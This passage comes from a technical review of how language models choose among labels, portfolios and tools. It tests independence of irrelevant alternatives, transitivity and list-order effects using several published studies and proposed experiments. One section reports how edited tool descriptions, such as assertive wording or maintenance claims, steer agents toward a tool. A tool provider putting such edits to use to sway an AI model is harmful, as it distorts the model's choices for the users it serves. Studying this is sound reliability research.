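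The unrelated topic moved the odds towards the right label on some items and away from it on others, so the average shift was only 0.05 nats. This average shift accounts for about a twentieth of the mean squared shift. A researcher who averaged the odds over all items before comparing them would have concluded that unrelated options hardly matter.

The effect doesn't show up in accuracy either. Jev picked the right label 85.5 percent of the time from two options and 85.3 to 86.1 percent of the time when a third was added. Its top choice changed on 5 to 6 percent of the banking items when the added option wasn't a paraphrase, compared with 1 percent between identical calls, but about as many changes corrected an error as introduced one.

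Labels similar to the wrong answer took probability from it, which is the similarity effect. Rajput and colleagues also reject the attraction effect based on this result, but their test of attraction was weak because the labels only resembled the wrong answer, whereas the decoy beer was an inferior version of its target. They leave a proper test with dominated options to future work.

Longer lists moved the odds further. With unrelated padding, the RMS shift from the two-option baseline grew from 0.26 nats at four options to 0.68 at 32 and 1.02 at 255. Padding with related labels had a smaller effect, reaching 0.80 nats at 255. By that length, unrelated padding had also lowered the odds of the right label by 0.31 nats on average.

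### What the paraphrase did

Jev's paraphrase test works like the earlier example of a second email tool, with the right label in place of the chat tool. Before the paraphrase was added, the right label's share averaged 65.6 percent and the wrong label's 34.4 percent. Under Luce's axiom, adding a duplicate as strong as the wrong label brings the total strength to 65.6 + 34.4 + 34.4 = 134.4, so the right label's share should fall to 65.6/134.4, or about 49 percent. Under elimination by aspects, an exact copy should leave the right label's share unchanged and split the wrong label's share equally between the wrong label and its copy.

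| Percentage of probability | Right label | Wrong label | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paraphrase | 65.6 | 34.4 | – |
| Predicted by Luce's axiom | 49 | 26 | 26 |
| Predicted by elimination by aspects | 65.6 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Observed | 64.0 | 23.6 | 12.4 |

The right label kept nearly all of its probability, so the paraphrase's probability came almost entirely from the original wording. But the paraphrase got only about a third of the two wordings' combined 36 percent, whereas an exact copy should get half.

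A paraphrase may be a weaker option than the original, but allowing for this raises Luce's prediction for the right label only from 49 to 56 percent, still well short of 64. This calculation assumes that the paraphrase has 12.4/23.6 of the original's strength, the ratio implied by Jev's own probabilities. The total strength is then 65.6 + 34.4 + 18.1 = 118.1, of which the right label has 65.6.

Under Luce's axiom, adding a paraphrase of the wrong label can't change the odds between the right label and the original wrong label, however weak or strong the paraphrase is. The log-odds of the right label against the original wrong one rose by 0.365 nats (95 percent confidence interval 0.335 to 0.396), which is 53 percent of the 0.693 rise that elimination by aspects predicts for an exact copy. The log-odds of the right label against the two wrong wordings combined fell by 0.110 nats. For an exact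 copy, Luce's axiom predicts a fall of 0.693 and elimination by aspects predicts none.

Rajput and colleagues conclude that both Luce's axiom and elimination by aspects fail. They are right about Luce's axiom, but their test rules out only the version of elimination by aspects that treats a paraphrase as an exact copy. If each wording has a few aspects of its own, the theory can reproduce the average shares in the table, although a fit with that many adjustable weights would be weak evidence for it.

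### Two other classifiers, and the price of fixed odds

Rajput and colleagues ran the same test on the contested items with two small local models. Kev-4B scores each option separately and then converts the scores to probabilities. For Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a general language model without further training, they put the whole list in the prompt and read off the probability of each label.

| | Jev | Kev-4B (separate scores) | Qwen (whole list in prompt) |
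|---|---|---|---|
| RMS shift from one added option, nats | 0.20–0.52 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.70–1.10 |
| Change in odds of right label against both wrong wordings, nats | −0.11 | −0.56 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy with 2 options, percent | 72.9 | 74.7 | 54.9 |
| Accuracy with 255 options, unrelated padding, percent | 62.7 | 57.8 | 49.7 |

Kev-4B followed Luce's axiom almost exactly, but this didn't help it on long lists. As the list grew, it went from slightly ahead of Jev to five points behind. When a label's score doesn't depend on the other labels, each added label is another chance for a wrong one to outscore the right one, and the model can't use the rest of the list to correct the mistake.

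Qwen's odds were the least stable, but it was also barely better than chance at choosing between two labels, so the instability may be due more to a weak model than to reading lists as a whole. On a typical item, an added option changed Qwen's odds by a factor of between two and three. Yet with the paraphrase, the log-odds between the right label and the original wrong one changed by an average of only −0.01 nats, which on its own would look like perfect agreement with IIA.

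The separate yes/no questions that lowered Jev's accuracy by 8.7 points did keep its odds stable. Rajput and colleagues found that no added option or padding then changed the ratio of the "yes" probabilities by more than 0.02 nats. With 128 options, the loss of accuracy grew to almost 16 points (69.3 percent with separate questions, against 84.9 percent with the whole list). Ties don't explain the loss, since only 3.9 percent of calls had a tie for first place. A developer who needs scores that are comparable across lists can get them from separate questions, but should still let the model see the whole list when it makes the choice.

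### Portfolios and a plainly worse third option

The evidence on general-purpose models comes from investment choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between two portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. They then added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either. The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning first.

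The study summarises violations of IIA in an index, 2 / (1 + exp(|D|)), where D is the change in the log-odds between the original two portfolios. An index of 1 means no change. The twelve models' averages ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. By contrast, all twelve scored perfectly on favouring a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk than its rival.

For the seven models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster read the scores behind the answers directly, so these results have no sampling noise. The next table converts their average index into the factor by which the odds changed. The last column divides the change in log-odds by each model's estimated response to return, which gives the change in expected return, in percentage points, that would have had the same effect. Both conversions are approximate.

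| Model | IIA index | Odds changed by a factor of | Equivalent in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 15.4 | 1.8 |

Measured in points of return, the useless third portfolio distorted Gemma 4's comparisons less than any other model's in the table, even though Gemma looks the least consistent and Llama 3.1 8B the most. Gemma responds very strongly to differences between portfolios, so its log-odds and the changes in them are all large. Llama 3.1 8B responds so weakly that its odds hardly change for any reason. Buchanan and Foster found that the index depended on response strength in the same way when they trained three copies of Llama to have identical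 risk preferences but different strengths of response. The index fell from 0.948 to 0.857 and then to 0.496 with each doubling of response strength.

A large change in the odds also doesn't always change the decision. If a model favours one portfolio by 1,000 to 1, a fifteenfold drop still leaves the odds at about 65 to 1. The study's interpretation is that the order of preference is fairly stable but its strength varies, which matters mainly when two options are close.

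The results for the hosted GPT and Claude models are less certain. GPT-4o scored 0.301 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.503, but both scores come from 50 sampled answers per menu. Because the index depends on the absolute size of the change, sampling noise tends to lower it even if the true odds don't change.

Across the twelve models in Buchanan and Foster's table, the correlation between scores for treating two identical portfolios alike and scores for IIA is only about 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, has the worst possible score on identical portfolios but one of the better scores for IIA. The table therefore gives little support to their suggestion that sensitivity to position and sensitivity to the menu go together, which they base on several models that failed to treat identical portfolios alike and also violated IIA badly.

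Training seems able to reduce menu dependence. When Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B only to be nearly risk-neutral, its IIA index was 0.355. When the training also penalised several kinds of inconsistency, including changes in the odds after a dominated option was added, the index on new menus was 0.948. The second model responded slightly more strongly to return, so weaker preferences can't explain the improvement.

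### The experiment on tools

Published work on tool calls comes close to testing independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) but doesn't quite do so. Babu and Iyer vary the visible menu but record whether the task succeeds, rather than which tool the model chooses. GPT-5.2 made fewer wrong calls when its menu held more kinds of flawed tool, but that result covers whole runs, so it doesn't isolate a single choice.

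The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues' email menus. Some menus offered one tool with a fuller description and one with a brief description. Others added a copy of the brief tool, identical except for a random two-letter suffix in the server's name. With the copy added, Gemini's coefficient for the fuller description rose from 1.59 to 3.50, an increase of 1.9 nats. If the two brief tools had merely split the calls that one of them used to get, the increase would have been 0.69. This hints at a menu effect beyond duplicates splitting calls, although pooling 50 different requests could account for some of the change.

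Jev's numbers shouldn't be applied to tools. Its options were short labels, while a tool has a name, a description and a schema. Jev reports a probability, while a model that calls tools makes one choice per run. One of Jev's two focal labels was also always wrong, so its odds measure confidence in the right answer rather than preference between equivalent tools. One small part of the study is closer to the format of a tool list. On 200 items, Rajput and colleagues replaced the names with neutral ones such as "Option 37" and moved the label text into a description, and the shifts didn't get smaller.

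The method carries over to tool choice, and suitable pairs of tools are easy to make. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) takes cases from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use, and adds a second tool with an identical interface and an edited description. Wang ran preregistered studies on pairs of tools, so fixing the analysis in advance is also practical. But these studies used only pairs, and the test needs a third tool.

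A pilot should come first, to find requests on which both A and B get at least 10 percent of calls in either order. Pairs that the model decides by position alone can't show any change in the odds. The main experiment would then use fresh runs, allow one call per run, try every order, and count runs without a call as a choice of their own. It needs at least these menus:

| Added to A and B | Change in log-odds of A against B if scores are fixed | What another result would suggest |
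|---|---|---|
| A harmless sentence in the instructions | 0 | The odds react to any change in the text |
| An unrelated tool | 0 | A menu effect, if the change is larger than the sentence causes |
| An exact copy of B under another name | 0 | Near +0.69, the model treats the copies as one option |
| A plainly worse version of B | 0 | Below 0, an attraction effect |

The harmless sentence is a control that the Jev study lacked. Adding an option also makes the input longer, and almost any edit can change a language model's probabilities. If an extra sentence shifts the odds as much as an unrelated tool does, IIA still fails in practice, but the model isn't really comparing the tools differently.

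Adding a copy of B is the test that matters most in practice. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (2026) reports that cloned code is pervasive in public collections of MCP servers and of Skills, which are packaged instructions and code for agents. Users who connect several servers may therefore have near-copies of a tool on their menus without knowing it.

Such an experiment needs about 50,000 calls, for one added tool and one model, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true RMS shift of 0.2 nats. That is roughly 63 requests, with two runs of each menu per request and 200 calls per run, and it assumes that the model splits its calls about evenly between A and B. Detecting a shift of 0.5 nats, like the one that Jev's paraphrase caused, would take about 8,000 calls.

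If an open-weight model doesn't reason before it calls a tool, a researcher can calculate the probability of each choice without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the tool's name. Repeated runs are still necessary for a model that reasons first, because the probabilities depend on the reasoning it has just written.

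## Are pairwise tool preferences transitive?

Preferences are simplest to measure on a menu of two tools, but results from different pairs are only useful together if they are consistent. If a model calls weather tool A more often than B, and B more often than C, a developer would like to conclude that it also calls A more often than C. No published study appears to have tested this directly on tool calls. The closest evidence comes from contests between differently worded tool descriptions, which produced a few cycles, though these may have causes other than intransitive preferences.

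### Running a round-robin and fitting utilities

In a round-robin, a researcher offers the model every pair from a set of equivalent tools. Six tools form 15 pairs, and listing each pair in both orders makes 30 menus. At 100 runs per menu, the experiment takes 3,000 calls. The request should stay the same throughout, because different requests can favour different tools.

The Bradley-Terry model then gives each tool a single utility, u, and predicts every pair from the difference between two utilities:

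ln(P(A over B) / P(B over A)) = u_A − u_B

The researcher sets one tool's utility to zero, and software finds the values for the others that make the observed choices most probable. One standard method works with the strengths, v, instead. It starts with equal strengths and repeats this update until they settle:

new v_i = (total wins of tool i) / (sum of n_ij / (v_i + v_j) over all opponents j)

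Here n_ij is the number of runs in which the model chose between i and j. At the solution, each tool's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If some group of tools never loses to the rest, no finite utilities fit. This same separation problem affected many of the coefficients for tool metadata.

Suppose the model calls A over B in 70 percent of runs and B over C in 70 percent. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of A over C should then be (7/3)², or 5.44 to 1, so the model should call A over C in 84.5 percent of runs. The relative strengths of A, B and C are 5.44, 2.33 and 1. If the odds stay the same when all three tools are offered together, the tools should get 62, 27 and 11 percent of calls. The round-robin tests the 84.5 percent prediction but not the three-tool shares, because a model whose pairwise choices fit Bradley-Terry perfectly can still violate IIA when a third tool is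 added.

### Misfits, cycles and noise

Going around a triple, the three utility differences cancel out. The Bradley-Terry model therefore requires that

L(A, B) + L(B, C) + L(C, A) = 0

where L(A, B) is the log-odds of A over B. With more tools, the same must hold for every triple. Seven tools form 35 triples, but only 15 of these conditions are independent, because the 21 pairs have 21 log-odds and the model has six free utilities to fit them with.

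A non-zero sum doesn't necessarily mean that the preferences form a cycle. The table gives four invented patterns, with shares in percent.

| Pattern | A–B | B–C | A–C | Sum of log-odds | Could random rankings produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect fit | 70–30 | 70–30 | 84.5–15.5 | 0 | yes |
| Misfit without a cycle | 70–30 | 70–30 | 60–40 | 1.29 | yes |
| Mild cycle | 60–40 | 60–40 | 40–60 | 1.22 | yes |
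| Steep cycle | 80–20 | 80–20 | 20–80 | 4.16 | no |

The misfit without a cycle has a slightly larger sum than the mild cycle, even though it has a clear order of A, then B, then C. A developer who only wants to know which tool the model favours could accept this misfit. But the fitted utilities would predict choices poorly. They imply 60 percent for A over B, 60 percent for B over C and 70 percent for A over C, which makes A over C look like the strongest of the three preferences when it is the weakest.

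With either cycle, all three fitted utilities are equal because each tool wins half its runs. The language model therefore appears indifferent, although it has a clear preference within every pair. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, a 2026 paper on training language models from preferences, describes the General Preference Model, which scores pairs of options instead of single ones. The score of A against B is minus the score of B against A, but the scores around a triple need not sum to zero, so the General Preference Model can represent a cycle.

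The last column of the table concerns a model that draws a complete ranking at random on each run. Any ranking can satisfy at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so their probabilities can't add up to more than 2. They add up to 1.8 in the mild cycle and 2.4 in the steep one. A cycle therefore rules out a random mixture of rankings only if its three majorities average more than two thirds.

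Sampling noise can also produce a cycle. If the model is indifferent within all three pairs, each pair's majority is a coin toss, and two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. Leaving exact ties aside, a quarter of such triples will show a cycle by chance. A researcher has to show that all three majorities are real, since reversing any one of them would restore a consistent order. With 200 runs per pair, a 60 percent majority is about 2.8 standard errors from an even split, while a 53 percent majority is less than one standard error away. A search through many triples needs a stricter threshold, because some chance cycles would otherwise pass the test.

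### When the first tool always wins

When a model always calls the first tool listed, as Claude did with some of Li and colleagues' email tools, a Bradley-Terry fit to data balanced across both orders rates every tool equally. These equal ratings look like indifference, but they don't show which tool the model prefers.

A strong position effect can almost completely hide a real preference. Suppose the model would call A over B in 73 percent of runs if order had no effect (log-odds of 1), and that listing a tool first adds 5 to its log-odds. A then gets 99.8 percent of calls when listed first and 1.8 percent when listed second. Averaged over both orders, A gets 50.8 percent of calls, so the fitted difference in utility is 0.03 instead of 1.

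One can avoid this by fitting a position term or by averaging the log-odds of the two orders instead of the shares. In this example, the log-odds of A are 6 and −4, which average to the true value of 1. Both methods work only if the model sometimes calls the tool listed second. If it never does, the pair should be recorded as "unknown" rather than "tied".

Milder position effects can make a correct utility model appear to fit badly. If tools A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and being listed first adds 2, then the language model, averaged over both orders, calls A over B in 61 percent of runs, B over C in 61 percent and A over C in 74 percent. Under the utility model, the first two figures imply 71 percent for the third, so the test shows a misfit caused entirely by the averaging. A constant advantage for the first tool can't create a cycle, though, because the tool with the higher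 utility still gets more than half of the calls.

### Tool descriptions in competition

*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests edited tool descriptions against each other on ten models, and the published version, *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, extends the tests to 17 models. The two tools in each test differ only in their descriptions, and every pair appears in both orders.

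The first experiments compared each edited tool description with the original. Some edits added assertive wording, a claim of active maintenance, an example of use, a well-known company's name or a numerical claim. Others changed the description's length, tone or language. Assertive wording led GPT-4.1 to choose the edited tool up to seven times as often as the original. With the most effective edits, both GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B used the edited tool more than ten times as often as the original.

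Qwen's result is striking because Qwen used only the first tool when the two were identical. If it made one call per case, a ratio above ten means that it called the edited tool in more than 80 percent of cases even when that tool came second. Weaker edits couldn't overcome the effect of position, and several of Qwen's comparisons ended in near-ties. Because position produced these near-ties, they don't show that Qwen preferred the two descriptions equally.

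Faghih and colleagues then took the best edit of each kind, plus one that combined several, and tested them against each other. If the Bradley-Terry model held, each edit's results against the original would be enough to predict these contests. Suppose assertive wording beats the original by 7 to 1 and the combined edit beats it by 10 to 1. The combined edit should then beat assertive wording by 10 to 7, or 59 percent of the time. Direct contests can test such predictions.

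*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* finds that the pooled results for the first ten models put the descriptions in a consistent order, with no cycles. Across the 17 models, assertive wording and the combined edit did best. Claims of active maintenance worked especially well on proprietary models, and larger models and reasoning models were still susceptible.

The results for individual models are less tidy. For three of the ten, they contain a clear candidate for a cycle:

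- The combined edit beats the usage example, which beats the original, which beats the combined edit.
- The company name beats the usage example, which beats the numerical claim, which beats the company name.
- The maintenance claim beats the usage example, which beats the company name, which beats the maintenance claim.

A fourth model has cycles, but their margins are under one percentage point, so they are probably noise. A fifth has a misfit among the combined edit, the maintenance claim and the original, but no cycle.

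The pooled results could easily hide such cycles. The model in the second cycle prefers the company name to the usage example, and the model in the third has the opposite preference. Averaging the two models would shrink or cancel both preferences, so the consistent order in the pooled results is no evidence that each model's preferences are transitive.

Three things make the cycles hard to interpret. One is how Faghih and colleagues count choices. A tool's correct usage rate is the share of cases in which the model calls it at least once with correct inputs and never with wrong ones, so a case in which the model calls both tools correctly counts toward both rates. The gap between the rates still shows which tool the model used alone more often, because the shared cases cancel out. But the rates don't determine the odds. Out of 100 cases, rates of 60 and 40 percent could come from 60 in which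 only A counts and 40 in which only B does, for odds of 1.5 to 1, or from 30 for A alone, 10 for B alone and 30 for both, for odds of 3 to 1. The rates are therefore enough to detect a cycle, but not to test exactly whether log-odds sum to zero.

The usage example appears in all three cycles, and it might help a model fill in a tool's inputs as well as making the tool more attractive. Help with inputs alone wouldn't explain the cycles. If an example multiplied a tool's correct usage by the same factor against every opponent, it would act like extra strength, and choices that followed Bradley-Terry would still follow it. The example's appearance in all three cycles may also be chance, since three triples drawn at random from seven descriptions share a member about half the time.

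Pooling different requests is a more serious problem. The contests cover many requests, each with its own tool, and a usage example might help more with a complicated function than with a simple one. If different edits win on different requests, the totals can form a cycle even if the model ranks the descriptions consistently on each request. A cycle rules out this explanation only if its majorities average more than two thirds.

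Chance could also explain a cycle. The seven descriptions (the original, the combined edit and five single edits) form 35 triples for each model, or 350 for ten models. Where position leaves most pairs close to a tie, a few stray calls can complete a cycle. Because the code is public, other researchers could check these triples by running each request repeatedly. For one request and one triple, 400 runs per pair would take 1,200 calls and put a 60 percent majority four standard errors from an even split.

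### Gambles, judges and moral dilemmas

Researchers have tested transitivity directly in other kinds of choice, including the choice of portfolios in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) handle the statistics most carefully in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, which tests ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on pairs of simple gambles.

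A 1969 study by Tversky used gambles to show how people's preferences can form a cycle. The riskiest gamble in one set offers $5.00 with a chance of 7 in 24, and the safest offers $4.00 with a chance of 11 in 24. Neighbouring gambles differ by only 1 in 24 in chance and 25 cents in prize. Someone who ignores such a small difference in chance will pick the larger prize in each neighbouring pair, but may still prefer the safest gamble to the riskiest because the difference in chance is then too large to ignore. A language model could do the same with tools if it ignored small differences in, say, how often weather data updates, but not large ones.

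Song and colleagues had language models make 60,000 choices between gambles, using five sets of five gambles, six ways of writing them and ten random seeds. They tested for weak stochastic transitivity and for a random mixture of transitive rankings, comparing each with a statistical model that allows any pattern of choices. Of 600 tests, 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten against the mixture and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 involved models that Meta had fine-tuned for chat or instructions, and seven involved Llama 3 8B Instruct.

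This is weaker support for transitivity than it looks. Song and colleagues pooled the two orders of each pair, so a language model that always chose "Gamble 1" would choose each gamble in exactly half its runs. The random mixture fits that pattern very well. By their calculation, only about 5 percent of all possible sets of choice probabilities satisfy the mixture's conditions, so the Bayes factor in its favour, which compares how well two statistical models predict the data, can reach at most about 20. A language model that ignored the gambles would score close to that maximum. For such a model, the test of weak stochastic transitivity would be inconclusive, because ties lie on the boundary between transitive and intransitive choices. Results from the base models, which had no fine-tuning, consistently favoured the mixture, and strong position effects would produce the same result. Separate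 results for each order would show whether position effects are the reason.

Non-transitive preferences matter in practice when language models act as judges. AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, has a judge model compare each system's answers with those of a single baseline. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* that the judges' preferences were non-transitive, so the ranking depended on the choice of baseline. Replacing the baseline with round-robin comparisons and a Bradley-Terry fit brought the ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, which relies on human votes. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings rose from 82.1 to 86.3 percent. If there are no ties, this means the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order rose from 91 to 93 percent.

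The same weakness affects any study that compares every tool with one reference tool. A round-robin is safer because the ranking doesn't depend on a single opponent. But the improvement Xu and colleagues found doesn't make the judges' choices transitive. The fit averages over the cycles, so the resulting utilities can still predict the wrong choice for particular pairs.

The strongest evidence of intransitive choices comes from Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models to compare city populations, isotope half-lives, jokes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders and with four question wordings. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old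 woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Their test measures how far choices fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C in 70 percent of runs but A beats C in only 60 percent, the shortfall is 10 percentage points. They averaged the shortfall over all triples and compared it with what noise would produce if every choice depended only on the difference between the two tools' scores. The average shortfall exceeded this noise level for nearly every combination of model and task. It did so for every combination when they analysed each wording and order separately, so pooling over orders can't explain the result. But with 19,600 triples per task, even small departures can be statistically significant, so the result doesn't mean that cycles are common.

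Chawla and colleagues propose that a model mixes several consistent rankings and uses one of them for each answer. A mixture of Bradley-Terry models often predicted new choices better than a single one. But for 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture has effectively only one ranking, so something other than a mix of rankings must be causing the violations there.

Testing the same idea on tools would require running a single request many times. In a round-robin that pools different requests, a mixture may fit better because different tools suit different requests, even if the model always ranks the tools the same way for a given request.

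## Does the order of the list decide?

In choice theory a menu is a set, so {A, B} and {B, A} are the same menu. But a language model reads its tools in sequence, and the same set in a different order can produce a different call. *Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes *order invariance* a separate requirement, meaning that each option must keep the same probability however the list is arranged. The paper defines Luce's axiom only for choosers that meet this requirement, which ordinary language models don't. Order effects complicate any test of IIA, because adding a tool often changes the positions of the others.

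### How order can imitate or hide a menu effect

Suppose A and B are equally strong, and being listed first multiplies a tool's strength by 4. From the list A, B, the model calls A in 80 percent of runs. The user then connects another server, whose tool C goes to the top of the list. Now neither A nor B is first, so the odds of the model choosing A over B fall from 4 to 1 to even. This change comes entirely from A losing first place, but it could be mistaken for C making A less appealing relative to B.

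To measure how much placement matters, Teng and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, to pick from lettered lists of options, which included tools, banking requests, news topics and elements of web pages. They then added one irrelevant option at a time. When the new option was at the end of the list, where it didn't move the others, the models switched from one original option to another 2 to 3 percent of the time. When it was in the most harmful of three positions, they switched 6 to 9 percent of the time, although taking the worst of three results inflates that figure somewhat.

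Order can also hide a menu effect. If a model always calls the first tool and the researcher balances the positions, the model looks indifferent between the tools. Its choices then satisfy IIA perfectly, but they don't show how it compares tools.

### What rotation controls

Cyclic rotation puts every tool in each position equally often, so no tool gets more calls just because it comes first more often than the others. But rotation doesn't make the tools' average shares of calls safe for testing IIA.

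Averaging each tool's share of calls over different list orders can make the odds between two tools change when a third is added, even if every tool's strength stays fixed. Suppose A has a strength of 9, B has a strength of 1, and first place multiplies strength by 10. Averaged over the lists AB and BA, A gets 73 percent of calls, for odds of 2.7 to 1. If C is added with a strength of 1, the average shares over ABC, BCA and CAB are 63 percent for A and 19 percent for B, for odds of 3.3 to 1. That change of 0.21 nats is about as large as the typical shift when Rajput and colleagues added an unrelated option to Jev's list. Averaging the log-odds of the separate lists instead gives 9 to 1 for both menus.

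Rotating the list also leaves A before B in most of the orders, four out of five when there are five tools. Suppose a model works down the list and calls the first tool that is good enough, and only A and B qualify. It calls B only when the list starts with B, so A gets 80 percent of the calls and B gets 20 percent, even though the model is indifferent between them. Adding the five rotations of the reversed list corrects this, because any one tool then comes before any other in five of the ten lists.

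Teng and colleagues found that shuffling their lettered lists once changed 7.1 percent of Gemma's answers and 7.4 percent of Qwen's. When they averaged over all rotations before taking the answer, a shuffle changed 2.3 and 3.0 percent, less than half as many.

### BiasBusters

*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how list order affects the choice among equivalent tools. The researchers sorted 50 real services from the marketplace RapidAPI into ten groups of five that do the same job, such as weather forecasting or language identification. Each group had 100 requests that all five services could answer. For each request, a model reasoned briefly and then made at most one call. The researchers ran every request five times, once for each rotation of the list, and repeated the experiment three times.

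They measured how far a model's choices depart from an even split:

tool bias = ½ × (sum over the five tools of |share of calls − 1/5|)

Order bias uses the same formula for the five positions in the list. Each measure is the fraction of calls that would have to change to make the split even, and ranges from 0 to 0.8 with five tools.

| Model | Tool bias | Order bias | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
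| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |

The models differed more in order bias than in tool bias. DeepSeek had the weakest preferences among tools and the strongest among positions in the list. Most of the models tended to favour the same services, and in the geocoding group some services got up to ten times as many calls as others.

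In most groups, one kind of bias was high and the other low. Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that models rely more on order when no tool clearly dominates. This is accurate, but part of the pattern follows from how the two biases are calculated. A model that always calls the same tool calls it once from each position, so its order bias is zero, while a model that always calls the first tool has a tool bias of zero.

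Suppose each tool has a fixed score and the tool listed first gets a constant bonus. The bonus would then change few choices when one tool scores much higher than the others, which predicts the remaining results. The model could therefore be choosing in the same way whether or not a group has a clear favourite.

Order can affect individual choices even when the measured order bias is low, because effects on different requests can cancel out. In a study of multiple-choice questions, *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a Llama model changed 53 percent of its answers after the options moved, yet its accuracy hardly depended on the position of the right answer.

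Blankenstein and colleagues also compared cyclic rotations with random orders for GPT-3.5. No service's share differed by more than about ten points between the two designs, which they take as evidence that the choice of design doesn't matter much. But ten points is a large difference for a service with, say, 20 percent of calls, and more than chance would usually produce with 500 runs per design.

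### What makes a tool the favourite

To explain why models prefer some tools over others, Blankenstein and colleagues first compared each service's share of calls with seven of its features, including its age, its number of parameters and the similarity between its description and the requests. They call similarity the strongest driver. The evidence is thin, since only 2 of the 21 correlations they report for three language models have p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about one. Their linear models also leave more than 60 percent of the variation unexplained.

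Their edits to the tool definitions are more convincing. Replacing the descriptions of Gemini's tools and parameters with random text shifted 45 percent of its calls to other tools, on average across groups. Scrambling only the favourite's description shifted 42 percent, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools shifted 34 percent. Changing names had smaller and less predictable effects, and scrambling only the parameter descriptions had the least effect.

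That last result seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that parameter schemas matter most, but Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the explanations of the parameters and kept the parameters' names and structure, which Li and colleagues varied.

Scrambling the descriptions and parameter explanations raised Gemini's tool bias to between 0.42 and 0.43, meaning its calls became more concentrated on particular tools. List order therefore doesn't automatically determine the choice when the descriptions carry no information. Something in the remaining text, perhaps a parameter's name, must have determined many of the choices.

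Training can also create preferences. Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text that repeatedly mentioned one language-identification service. The service's share of calls rose from 0.6 to 12.2 percent after a third of the training, and ended at 12.8 percent. An even split would have given it 20 percent, so the training partly corrected the model's earlier underuse of the service, although the researchers describe the change as amplifying bias. They also compared the trained model only with the model before training. A second run on neutral text would show how much of the rise came from the mentions.

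### Smaller menus and swapped descriptions

In one *BiasBusters* experiment, Blankenstein and colleagues gave Qwen3 235B menus of two, three or four of the five sentiment-analysis services, which judge whether a text is positive or negative. They chose the most popular services, the least popular or a random selection, and measured bias as a percentage of the maximum possible for that menu size. With two tools, bias depended heavily on which services they had chosen. With three or four it varied less, and it didn't steadily rise or fall with menu size. They conclude that the menu's composition matters more than its size.

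This pattern is consistent with IIA, because Luce's model also predicts it. The table shows the tool bias the model predicts, as a percentage of its maximum, for five tools with fixed strengths of 40, 40, 10, 8 and 2 if order has no effect.

| Menu size | Strongest tools | Weakest tools |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 60 |
| 3 | 33 | 35 |
| 4 | 42 | 56 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 |

In these invented figures, the two strongest tools split the calls evenly, so a menu of just those two shows no bias, while the two weakest split them 80 to 20. Which tools are on the menu affects bias a lot at size two and less at sizes three and four. Among the weakest tools, bias falls, rises and falls again as the menu grows, even though the odds between any two tools never change. If the tool listed first got a bonus, order bias would also vary with which tools are on the menu.

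A test of IIA has to compare the same two tools across menus. Here, if IIA holds, the weakest two should split their calls 4 to 1 on every menu that includes both. Blankenstein and colleagues' design allows such comparisons because the two least popular services appear together in menus of two, three, four and five. An analyst would need to compare the log-odds across menus separately for each request and each list order, because pooled shares can change even when the scores don't.

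The swapped descriptions need the same check. In one group, the swap helped the least popular tool only modestly but unexpectedly changed the shares of tools that nobody had edited. Blankenstein and colleagues suggest that this kind of edit reconfigures the whole set of preferences. Fixed scores can also change the unedited tools' shares. Suppose A, B, C and D have scores of 12, 4, 3 and 1, and A's better description multiplies a tool's score by 4. Swapping the descriptions of A and D changes their scores to 3 and 4. The total falls from 20 to 14, so B's share rises from 20 to 29 percent and C's from 15 to 21 percent.

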